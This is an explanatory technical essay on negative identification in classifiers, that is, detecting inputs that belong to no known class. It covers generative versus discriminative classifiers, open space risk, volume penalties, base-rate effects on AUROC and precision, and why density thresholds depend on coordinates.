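# Negative identification in generative classification: why models struggle to say what an input is not

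## What a generative classifier computes, and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of several categories. Most classifiers are trained on a fixed list of categories, called the known classes, and developers usually build and test them on the assumption that every later input will belong to one of these classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It often fails outside the laboratory. A system that reads road signs will eventually receive a newly introduced sign or a picture of an animal, and the right answer is then that the input belongs to none of the known classes.

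Negative identification is a descriptive name for giving that answer. Researchers publish on it under other headings: out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, open-set recognition, novelty detection and abstention. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) bring the first three together with anomaly detection and outlier detection. They say that the five fields developed in isolation and that the subtle differences between their definitions confuse researchers. Open-set recognition and OOD detection have differed mainly in how researchers set up the benchmark, according to Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. Abstention is broader because it also covers inputs that belong to a known class but are hard to classify. Here, "junk" means any input that belongs to no known class,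 whether it is static or a sharp picture of something else.

A discriminative classifier models only p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. Training divides the whole space of possible inputs among the known classes. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a linear classifier that, after learning to tell handwritten 0s from 6s, labels a 9 as a 6.

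A density-based generative classifier takes a longer route. For each class it models p(x|y), the way inputs of that class are distributed, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The prior p(y) is how common class y is, regardless of the input. The denominator p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all the known classes, so it measures how plausible the input is under those classes taken together. Dividing by p(x) makes the resulting posteriors, p(y|x), add up to one. Because p(x) is the same for every class, it doesn't affect which class has the highest posterior, and many implementations never compute it.

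But p(x) is the only quantity in the formula that indicates whether the input is plausible at all. If p(x|y) were a trillion times smaller for every class, the posterior would be the same.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose the input is a single number and there are two known classes, equally common. Both classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the first centred on −2 and the second on 2. The classifier then receives the input x = 10.

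The input at 10 lies 12 standard deviations from the first centre and 8 from the second. A normal density falls off as exp(−d²/2), where d is that distance, so the density at 10 is about 2 × 10⁻³² under the first class and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ under the second. The odds for the second class are exp((144 − 64)/2) = e⁴⁰, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1, and a computer would print its posterior as 1. But a genuine member of the second class would land at 10 or beyond only about six times in 10¹⁶ draws. These results are consistent because the posterior is conditional on the input having come from one of the two classes.

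The classifier even becomes more confident as an input moves farther from both classes. In this example the odds for the second class are e⁴ˣ, so a typical member at x = 2 gets odds of about 3,000 to 1, far lower than the odds for the outlier at x = 10. An input at 0, halfway between the centres, gets even odds. A rule that rejected inputs with uncertain posteriors would therefore reject 0 and accept 10, although p(x) is about 10¹³ times higher at 0.

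A test on p(x) gets both cases right. Rejecting everything with p(x) below 0.001 removes the input at 10, keeps the one at 0, and wrongly rejects fewer than one true member in a thousand. (One could also add a third class for junk, but that would require specifying what junk looks like.) However, the threshold of 0.001 is meaningful only relative to the units of the input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that the density at a point is not a probability and must be integrated over a region to give one. If the same inputs are recorded in millimetres instead of metres, every density drops by a factor of a thousand, so the threshold would have to change too.

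For real images, the part of the log-density that determines the class is tiny compared with the rest. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) calculated this for ten classes in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. The posterior for the right class reaches 99.999% when the density under that class is about a million times the density under each of the others, a gap of about 6 in base-10 logarithms. The log-density of an image runs into the thousands and varies between images by far more than 6. An image paired with the wrong label therefore does not stand out as improbable, even when the classifier is sure of the right label.

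The same imbalance affects training. A model that learns only by raising the density of its training data gains almost nothing from telling the classes apart. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a model that Fetaya and colleagues trained this way classified 56.8% of images correctly. When they added a reward for correct classification to the training objective, accuracy rose to 83.2%, but the model fit the images slightly less well.

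### When the model writes the label

"Generative" also has a newer sense, which refers to generating the label. A label-generating model is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that receives an input and a prompt and writes a label as text. It need not model the input to do this. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) write in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that language models now do tasks such as sentiment analysis discriminatively, by sampling from p(y|x).

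The missing p(x) thus leaves the same gap, as a made-up example shows. A model receives a photograph of a bus and a prompt with two options, cat and dog. With no restriction on its output, it would write "dog" with probability 0.0003 and "cat" with probability 0.0001, and nearly all the remaining probability would go to other words. If the surrounding software reads only the two permitted labels and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, "dog" gets 75%. As at x = 10, the rescaled figures no longer show that both probabilities were tiny. A model answering in free text can write "neither", though models often name a listed label anyway.

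With such models, the known classes also depend on the labels the user supplies, not on the training data. Miyai and colleagues make this point about CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches label texts but doesn't write them. An input is out-of-distribution if it fits none of the supplied texts, regardless of what was in CLIP's training data, so the bus counts as junk here only because the user didn't include "bus" among the labels.

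### Rejecting an input, and counting the errors

*BOOD* (2025) says a reliable classifier must both sort inputs that belong to known classes and flag inputs that do not, and it treats the flagging as a yes-or-no decision. A rejection rule, normally a score and a threshold, makes that decision. *Face-trace* (2026) describes an early and still familiar score, the maximum softmax probability. This is the highest class probability the network produces after the softmax function turns its raw outputs into numbers that sum to one. The rule rejects inputs with a low maximum, and it accepted the input at 10.

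Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the known classes. Inputs that do are called near OOD, and those that have little in common with the known classes are called far OOD. Miyai and colleagues describe a common benchmark that uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the known classes and other datasets for the OOD inputs. Their subjects differ so much that telling them apart may be easy. Newer benchmarks split ImageNet's own categories into known and unknown classes, as open-set researchers had long done with smaller collections. One of those older benchmarks has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones.

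Two measures recur in the results, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen junk input gets a higher junk score than a randomly chosen member of the known classes; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports an average AUROC about six percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier detectors. FPR95 is the share of junk that the rule wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of true members.

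A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. If the junk scores of genuine inputs and of junk inputs follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 43%, meaning that a threshold that keeps 95% of genuine inputs also lets in that share of the junk.

### The early hope

Since a density-based classifier can compute p(x), the obvious remedy is to use it. Bishop proposed this in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. The paper addresses an industrial concern that nobody could show a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and it names novel inputs as an important source of error. Bishop set out a quantitative procedure for measuring novelty and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the general method, which is to fit a density to the training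 inputs and make no prediction where that density is low, because the classifier probably saw too few examples there for its output to be reliable.

Two decades later, image generators worked well enough to try this on pictures. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained one generator for each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. To classify an image, their program searched for the closest picture each generator could produce and chose the digit whose generator came nearest. They used the remaining distance as the measure of confidence. They then added 31,460 handwritten characters from other alphabets to the MNIST test images, after removing some that a person would take for digits. The added characters made up 76% of the test set.

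On the mixture, an ordinary discriminative network gave its maximum confidence to 5,644 images, 343 of which were foreign characters, so no threshold could bring its error rate below 6.1%. The generators' error rate fell to zero as the threshold tightened. The closest images they could produce of a foreign character that the network had mistaken for a digit were about ten times as far off as their images of digits. The generators were somewhat less accurate than the network at classifying digits (97.8% or 98.4%, depending on the type of generator), but using them to reject images and the network to classify the rest worked at least as well as the network alone at every threshold.

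Wang and colleagues wrote that their method "knows when it does not know". That was fair for this test, but the test was easy, with strokes on a plain background, and they said they knew of no generator that could reliably capture realistic photographs. Their score also measured distance between pixels, not density, so the result supports Bishop's recipe only indirectly. A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues found that deep generative models can assign junk inputs a higher density than their own training data, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that this still happens often.

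### Better on known classes, under changed conditions

Density-based classifiers have done well at a different task, and the two tasks are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. Li and colleagues built such classifiers from current generative models. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. Their program adds noise to the test image, has the model estimate that noise once for each candidate class, and picks the class with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model with a special symbol for the class at the start of each passage, then measured how well each symbol predicted the words that followed.

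They compared these generative classifiers with discriminative networks on five benchmarks where a misleading pattern in the training data weakens or reverses at test time. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the kind of bird during training, and each model is scored on the group of images where it does worst. They trained all the models from scratch and didn't use knowledge of the test-time change to tune them.

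| Benchmark | Standard discriminative training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair, with few blond men) | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years, worst region) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
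| CivilComments (toxic comments, worst group) | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The figures are the percentage of inputs classified correctly under the changed conditions. The generative classifier scores highest in every row, though by only half a percentage point on CelebA. Under the original conditions, it scored highest on three of the five datasets and did much worse than standard training on CivilComments, with 79.8% against 90.6%.

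Li and colleagues suggest that a discriminative network can get most training examples right from the background alone, after which its errors are too small to drive further learning. A model of p(x|y) has to account for the bird as well as the water. Another possible explanation is that learning to model text helps in general. They tested this on CivilComments by also training a discriminative model to predict the text without the class. Its accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 35%, against 61.4% for the generative classifier. But in a simplified setting with normally distributed features, logistic regression overtook the generative method once the genuinely informative feature became noisy enough. They also say that running the diffusion version currently takes too much computation to be practical.

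Some of these scores are out-of-distribution accuracy in the sense Li and colleagues use the term. The framework of Yang and colleagues distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different, from semantic shift, where they belong to none of the listed classes. The table includes no semantic shift, because every test input belonged to a known class. A waterbird photographed over land, for example, is still a waterbird. The procedure also had no way to return "neither". Given a photograph of a bus, the Waterbirds classifier would still have named a kind of bird, because it takes the class with the largest p(x|y) p(y), however small that value is.

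## The needle in a haystack: how much lies outside the known categories

People often compare negative identification to finding a needle in a haystack, but they mean three different situations. In the first, the haystack is the set of all possible inputs, and members of the known classes are a minute part of it. In the second, the haystack is a stream of known-class members, and the needle is an occasional input that belongs to no known class, such as an animal in front of a road-sign reader. In the third, the needle is a member of a known class and the haystack is everything else, as when a biologist runs a classifier for one species of fish over footage of everything that swims past a camera.

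The size of the space helps explain why classifiers give known labels to things unlike anything in their training data. How far a user can trust an alarm or an acceptance depends instead on how common junk is among the inputs the classifier receives.

### Counting the possible images

A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. With 3,072 values and 256 settings for each, there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of this size, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

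Almost all of these images look like static. For a rough idea of the proportion, suppose a compression program could store any real photograph of this size in three bits per colour value instead of eight. There could then be at most 2⁹²¹⁶ such photographs, or about 10²⁷⁷⁴. That is far more than the world's cameras will ever take, but it is only one in 10⁴⁶²⁴ of the possible images, and photographs of cats would be a smaller fraction still.

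The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 cover almost none of a space this large, so a classifier has to make some assumption to label the rest. This is true even in a much smaller space. Inputs with 40 yes-or-no attributes come in about a trillion varieties, and the training data alone can't determine whether an unseen variety belongs to a category. Learning methods therefore favour some ways of dividing the space over others, usually simple ones.

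A few thousand examples of cats are a fair guide to the next cat because cats share ears, fur and a certain shape. A bus, a chest X-ray and a square of static have little in common except that they aren't cats, so a network that has learned to separate cats from buses and static may have learned nothing that helps it reject X-rays. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues quote Zhou and Huang's adaptation of a line from Tolstoy, which says that positive examples are all alike but "each negative example is negative in its own way". Developers can still collect negative examples and train on them, but Scheirer and colleagues warn that even object detectors trained on millions of negative examples end up biased towards the kinds in the collection.

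They also propose a measure of how open a recognition problem is, based on the number of classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the classifier has to identify. If all three counts are equal, openness is zero. The older benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes has 20 training classes, 20 target classes and 200 testing classes, which gives an openness of 57%. With 1,980 unknown classes, it would be 86%. The formula does not measure how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, so a benchmark of near OOD inputs and a much easier one of far OOD inputs can have the same openness.

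### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues begin with the linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible gap on either side of it. In their example, an SVM learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds. The wide gap reduces mistakes between dogs and birds, but nothing limits how far the dog region extends away from the boundary. The SVM therefore labels any raccoon on the dog side as a dog, however far it lies from every dog in the training set.

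Their measure of this danger is open space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 wherever the classifier assigns the class in question and 0 everywhere else. S is a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class, and O is the open space inside it, meaning the part far from those examples. The numerator is the volume of open space that receives the label, and the denominator is the total volume that receives it. A risk of 0.9 means that 90% of the volume labelled "dog" is far from any dog in the training data.

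For a flat boundary, the risk is easy to work out. Draw a ball of radius r around the training examples and count everything beyond it, out to a larger radius R, as open space. If the boundary passes through the common centre, the class gets half of each ball. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so

R_O = 1 − (r/R)ᵈ

In two dimensions, with R twice r, the risk is 75%. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph, R need only be 1% larger than r for all but about five parts in 10¹⁴ of the "dog" territory to be open space. Since an SVM sets no limit on R, the risk approaches 1. (Pixel values do stop at 0 and 255, but the features that a classifier computes from them often have no such limits.)

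Scheirer and colleagues measure open space by volume and treat all of it alike, because far from the training data there is no reason to prefer one label to another. They say that other definitions are possible, and that a more precise one would need the frequencies of the unknown classes, which nobody knows. Open space risk therefore measures how far a label extends beyond the evidence, but it can't be used to estimate how often the label will be wrong. A huge region may contain only static that no camera will ever record, while a region of negligible volume may contain every photograph of a wolf.

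A classifier could keep the risk at zero by accepting only its training examples. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open set recognition as minimising the sum R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_O is the risk, R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the weight of that error. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the SVM's, on the far side of the dogs, so the dog region becomes a slab and the raccoon can fall outside it.

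The slab's share of the surrounding ball shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so they put their open space risk at zero in this simplified model. But the slab extends without limit in every direction parallel to its two faces. Nearly all of it is therefore open space too under the ratio defined above, which compares open space with the volume that gets the label.

Deep networks have a version of the same problem. In *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, Jang and Kim (2020) point out that a typical network turns an image into a list of features and then applies a single output layer. This layer gives each class a linearly separated region of the feature space, which is likely to include areas where no members of the class fall. These areas do no harm in ordinary classification because training moves the known classes apart. Jang and Kim instead give each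 class its own small network on top of the shared features, so its boundary can bend around the members. They report better combined precision and recall than earlier methods on three types of image dataset.

### Penalising volume

AI safety researchers reached a similar idea by asking how to give a machine a goal by example. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) used the example of a machine that is shown five burritos. The machine should draw a boundary that covers as little as possible while leaving room for a new burrito that isn't a molecular copy of the first five, rather than adopt the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things.

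Taylor et al. (2016) call this a conservative concept and illustrate it with a machine that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 of them and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept that fits the data may include absurdly small screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The smallest possible concept includes only the 10,000 originals, so the machine could never make a new one. The right concept lies between these two, and Taylor et al. say they don't know whether "conservative" describes a single natural kind of boundary.

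Alex Turner turned the idea into a training objective in *Open-Category Classification*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the classifier's errors, and usually adds a penalty for complexity. Turner adds another penalty for the amount of space that the classifier gives to known classes:

total loss = L(y, f_θ(x)) + λ₁R(θ) + λ₂V̂(f_θ)

L is the error on a training example x with the true label y, and θ are the classifier's adjustable weights. R(θ) is the complexity penalty, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The new term is based on V, the fraction of all possible inputs to which the classifier gives a known label. For any sensible classifier, V would be far too small to affect the sum, so Turner replaces it with a rescaled version, V̂, whose exact form he does not specify.

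The three terms must be balanced against one another. The volume penalty shrinks the region labelled "cat", and without the complexity penalty that region would shrink to a contorted shape around the training images alone. An unusual cat might at first fall outside the region, because one error adds a smaller penalty than the extra volume needed to include it. As similar cats join the training set, the errors add up until extending the boundary gives a lower total penalty. "Unknown" is therefore the default label, and a known class's region grows only when there are enough examples to justify the added volume.

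V is hard to compute because nobody can run a classifier on all 10⁷³⁹⁸ small images. Turner's own example, colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, has about 10⁴⁷³⁴⁷⁹. Random sampling hardly helps. If a classifier labels none of a million random images "cat", its V is probably below three in a million. A classifier with a V of one in ten million would usually give that result, and it would still accept 10⁷³⁹¹ of the small images as cats. Turner therefore says that random sampling is useful only for checking whether a class extends indefinitely in some direction.

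He considers several other ways to estimate the volume:

- A decision tree, which classifies an input by a series of simple questions about its values, allows an exact count. If a tree for a single grey pixel answers "dog" for values of 200 and above, dogs get 56 of the 256 values, or 22%. The count for a larger tree is a sum over its branches. Researchers can convert a neural network into a tree, but that requires more training, and the tree may not match the network closely.
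- One could trace the class boundaries by searching for inputs near them, either with adversarially generated examples or with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier results to choose the next point to test.
- For a neural network, one could record how strongly each unit in the first layer responds to random images, draw simulated responses from those records, feed them to the next layer, and continue to the output. Turner expects that this might do no better than random sampling, because it would rarely produce anything like a cat.
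- His preferred option is to compress the images first. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to reduce each image to a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. The classifier would work on these lists, and a program would probe the compressed space from the outside until it hit the edge of a known class.

The last proposal relies on the fact that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. The program could therefore locate the outer surface of a class and ignore the interior. The computation needed for probing still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, though from a much lower starting point than with the original images.

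A more serious problem is that the encoder must map every input, including junk, to some point in the compressed space. Turner acknowledges that this space needs enough dimensions to keep unknown inputs away from the known classes. An encoder trained only on cats and dogs may well give a bus the same few numbers as a cat, and shrinking the cat region could not then exclude the bus without also excluding that cat.

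It also matters whether the volume V̂ and the error L are added or multiplied. A reader of *Open-Category Classification* suggested multiplying them, then withdrew the suggestion. A classifier that calls everything unknown has zero volume, so the product is zero even though every training example is wrong. A sum still counts those errors, but it can favor the same classifier if the volume penalty is too strong. Suppose that rejecting every training example gives an average error of 1, while accepting them all correctly gives zero error but a volume penalty of 1.2. Ignoring complexity, the classifier that rejects everything has the lower total. Since V̂ has no natural scale, researchers have to find a suitable weight by experiment.

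Turner's post contains no such experiment. He suggests comparing a volume-penalising classifier with an ordinary one on inputs so small that a computer can check them all. Four-by-four-pixel black-and-white images would work, since there are only 65,536 of them. Success would show that the objective works as intended when V is exact, but not whether any approximation of V is good enough for photographs.

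The closest method that has been tested comes from *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025), which studies programs that identify what a user's message is asking for. The method surrounds each known class with an ellipsoid, expands it to cover the known examples, and contracts it to exclude synthetic examples that stand in for unknown requests. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on several sets of such messages. This supports the general idea of bounded regions that training both expands and contracts, but the method relies on synthetic examples for the contraction and does not measure volume or penalize empty space.

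Small volume isn't enough. A comment on *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, another post about the burrito problem, calls acceptable burritos "a really narrow and twisty target" among all arrangements of atoms. Most arrangements whose nearest example is a burrito would be poisonous. A compact, smooth region around the example burritos could therefore contain mostly junk, unless the classifier first represents burritos by features that matter, such as which molecules they contain.

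Taylor et al. also mention accepting only inputs that are unambiguously positive. In the "knows what it knows" framework, a learner keeps every rule that remains plausible given the data and answers only when all of them agree. They illustrate it with an old story about a network that learned to tell Soviet from American tanks by the brightness of the photographs. A learner that kept both "tank type" and "brightness" as candidate rules would request help with a photograph of an American tank in sunshine. But efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules, and the guarantees require one of the rules to be correct. The framework also isn't designed for inputs outside the known categories. Both rules would classify a photograph of a bus as a Soviet or American tank, and if they agreed, the learner would answer with confidence.

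### Rare junk and rare members

How often junk arrives does not depend on how much of the input space lies outside the known categories. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is junk, and that a detector catches 95% of the junk but also wrongly flags 5% of the members of known categories. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are junk and 99,900 are members. The detector flags 95 junk inputs and 4,995 members, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

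Now suppose that only 1 in 100 inputs is a member, and that a classifier accepts 95% of members and 5% of junk. Out of 10,000 inputs, it accepts 95 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 junk inputs, so about 16% of the inputs it accepts are members.

Both figures follow because a positive result multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19. Odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999, and odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. To get even odds in the example with rare members, the classifier would have to accept less than 1% of the junk while still accepting 95% of the members.

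Whether 16% is good enough depends on how the accepted documents are used. A lawyer searching an archive in which one document in 100 is relevant would find about five relevant documents in a random 500, but about 80 in 500 that the classifier had accepted, which saves a great deal of reading. But a program that acted on every acceptance without review would be wrong about five times in six.

### Reading an AUROC

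The detector in these examples catches 95% of junk and wrongly flags 5% of members. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in a table of results. A stricter threshold would make the alarms more reliable but would miss more junk. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is junk, a threshold strict enough to make half the alarms correct would catch only about half the junk.

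AUROC compares inputs in pairs, one positive and one negative, so it does not change with the proportion of positives, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose alerts were right only 7.6% of the time when 2% of cases were attacks.

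Precision, the share of alarms that are right, does depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, so a benchmark's precision figure applies only to streams with a similar proportion. The detector that got 2% of its alarms right would get 98% right if 76% of the inputs were junk, as in the test by Wang and colleagues. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) deals with this by reporting average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, separately for each proportion of OOD inputs.

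FPR95 needs similar care, because researchers use the name for two quantities. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, as here, it is the share of junk accepted, whereas *What Information Matters?* defines it as the share of members rejected when the threshold catches 95% of junk. The two are equal if the score curves are mirror images, but real curves needn't be. A user needs the share of junk accepted when a stream has few members, but when it has little junk, the number of false alarms depends on the share of members rejected.

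Rarity also makes it hard to measure how much junk a detector misses. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues developed a method that guarantees a chosen detection rate, with high probability, from a set of clean members and an unlabelled mixture of members and junk. It requires an upper bound on α, the share of junk in the mixture. The principle is subtraction. For any threshold,

share of mixture accepted = (1 − α) × share of members accepted + α × share of junk accepted

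The clean set gives the share of members accepted, so one can solve for the share of junk accepted. The junk doesn't have to be described in advance, because the mixture already contains the kind to be caught. This helps because other researchers have proved that no detector can work against every possible kind. But the calculation divides by α, the share of the mixture that is junk, and this magnifies any sampling error. If α is 1 in 1,000, an error of 0.005 percentage points in the measured share of the mixture accepted becomes an error of 5 percentage points in the estimated share of junk accepted. With a threshold that accepts about 95% of the mixture, reducing the typical sampling error to 0.005 percentage points would take roughly 20 million inputs.

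## What a class for everything else would have to contain

Bayes' rule can accommodate a class for junk. Suppose that a share π₀ of all inputs is junk with density p₀(x), and that each known class k has share πₖ and density p(x|k), with all the shares adding up to one. The probability that an input x is junk is then

P(junk | x) = π₀p₀(x) / (π₀p₀(x) + Σₖ πₖp(x|k))

Junk is more likely than not when its own term outweighs the terms of the known classes together, so the classifier should reject x when

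π₀p₀(x) > Σₖ πₖp(x|k)

This rule treats the two possible errors as equally harmful. If accepting junk does ten times as much harm as rejecting a member, the left side should be multiplied by ten.

Training on the known classes supplies everything on the right side except the overall share of members, and nothing on the left. Someone has to choose a p₀ that assigns a density to buses, X-rays and static and still integrates to one.

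### The junk class inside a density threshold

Rejecting every input whose density falls below a fixed threshold seems to avoid that choice. To see that it doesn't, let p(x) be the density under the known classes taken together, as before. Dividing both sides of the rule by the share of members, 1 − π₀, turns it into

reject when p(x) < p₀(x) × π₀/(1 − π₀)

If p₀ has the same value everywhere, the right side is constant and the rule is a fixed density threshold. So anyone who uses such a threshold ranks inputs as if junk were spread evenly over the input space. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) trace this interpretation to Bishop's 1994 paper.

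In the example of the two classes on a line, centred on −2 and 2, suppose 1% of inputs are junk, spread evenly between −50 and 50. The density of junk is then 0.01 everywhere in that range, and its term in the rule is 0.0001.

| Input | Junk term | Known-class terms | Probability of junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10 | 0.0001 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | all but 1 in 40 billion |
| x = 0 | 0.0001 | 0.053 | 0.19% |
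| x = 2 | 0.0001 | 0.198 | 0.05% |

The classifier now rejects 10, which it used to put in the second class with near certainty, and it still accepts 0. It accepts any input between about −5.9 and 5.9. That range contains 12% of the junk and all but one in 20,000 members.

Junk at x = 2 is part of that 12%. It has the same value as a typical member, and knowing more about junk would not necessarily help. If all the junk followed a normal distribution centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct probability of junk at 2 would still be only 17%, because members are much more common.

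On a line, a poor guess about the range of junk matters little. Making the range a hundred times wider moves the boundaries only from 5.9 to 6.9, because a normal density falls steeply. With photographs the guess matters much more, because junk spread evenly over all possible images is static. Such a junk class would give each of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible small colour images a probability of 10⁻⁷³⁹⁸. A model good enough to store a real photograph in three bits per colour value gives that photograph a probability of about 10⁻²⁷⁷⁴. Even if a model of cats gave a bus a probability 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times lower than that, the bus would still be 10³⁶²⁴ times more probable under the cat model than under the junk class, and the rule would accept it as a cat.

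In practice, developers avoid this outcome by setting the threshold from data, for example so that it accepts 95% of the class's members. But if they also took the uniform junk class literally, that threshold would imply prior odds of about 10⁴⁶²⁴ to 1 that any given input is junk. In effect, they use the uniform class only to rank inputs, and that ranking also has a weakness.

### Uniform in which coordinates?

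A workshop makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The side length x has density 2x, so small cubes are rare. The workshop could equally well record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³. Any of these three measurements identifies the cube, but the cube's density depends on which one is used.

| Cube | Density by side | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of 0.1 m | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
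| Side of 0.9 m | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

A rule that flags the 5% of cubes with the lowest probability density picks out those with sides under 22 cm if it calculates density over side length, and those with sides over 97 cm if it calculates density over volume. Over face area, every cube has the same density, so the rule can't rank them.

The figures follow from the change-of-variables formula. When a function f replaces x with f(x), the new density is the old one divided by |f′(x)|, the factor by which f stretches the line at that point. With several variables, the divisor is the factor by which f changes volume near the point. Switching from metres to millimetres stretches everything equally, so the ranking by density stays the same. Measuring cubes by volume instead of side length can change the ranking, because it moves the values for small cubes closer together and those for large cubes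 further apart.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) apply this formula to detectors in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that whether an object is an outlier shouldn't depend on how it is encoded, if the encoding loses no information. Density thresholds violate this principle. For practically any ranking of the inputs, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible change of coordinates that makes the density follow that ranking, and it alters only one coordinate. With two or more coordinates, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a chosen member and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

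Cameras, colour processing and downsampling all transform an image before a model receives it, and engineers chose those steps for reasons unrelated to detection. In an example with ordinary pixel values, Le Lan and Dinh generate an image that is almost entirely near-black, with a few white pixels that a viewer would notice at once. The white pixels occupy such a small part of the colour range that their density equals that of the black ones, so a threshold on the true density flags only a particular dark grey.

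Le Lan and Dinh's proof assumes that the members' density is above zero everywhere. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object that junk may lie where members never occur, so its true density is zero and no change of coordinates can raise it above a member's. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. The objection is sound for a perfect density without such noise, but trained models usually spread some density over the whole space, so a change of coordinates can still alter their rankings.

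Comparing p(x) with an explicit p₀(x) avoids this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. If junk cubes have evenly spread side lengths, the ratio is 2x whether the workshop records sides or volumes. Without an explicit p₀, the choice of coordinates implicitly chooses one.

### Why no detector catches all junk

Whatever p₀ a designer chooses, some kinds of junk will get through unless the rejection rule rejects every input. Any other rule accepts some region of the input space, and it catches none of the junk if all of it falls in that region. For example, the classifier that accepts everything between −5.9 and 5.9 misses all the junk if it is spread evenly between 1 and 3.

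This argument depends on choosing the junk after the threshold is fixed, so a stricter threshold might catch some of it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for any score, even one computed from the true distribution of the members, there are junk distributions on which the score does no better than guessing at any threshold. It rejects the same share of junk as of members, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

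The proof works because a score reduces each input to a single number, so many different inputs share a score. Replacing junk inputs with others that have the same scores changes the junk but not the distribution of scores. In the example on the line, p(x) has the same value at x and −x. Removing the minus signs from a sample of ordinary members makes every value positive, which changes the distribution. But p(x) stays the same for each member, so no threshold on p(x) can separate the two samples.

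Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a round, normally distributed cloud of points in two dimensions. They move every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre, and the log-densities don't change. A score based on direction would detect the diagonal, but it would miss junk that differed from class members only in distance from the centre. Making a detector better at catching one kind of junk can therefore make it worse at catching another.

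The theorem guarantees only that some troublesome distributions exist, so it does not rule out detecting a photograph of a bus. The distributions in the proof consist of inputs that could be members. Once the minus signs are removed, nearly every value is a valid example of the second class. Zhang and colleagues doubt that real benchmarks look like this, since nobody would expect the distribution behind CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to produce a house number. They attribute failures on such images to errors in the estimated densities.

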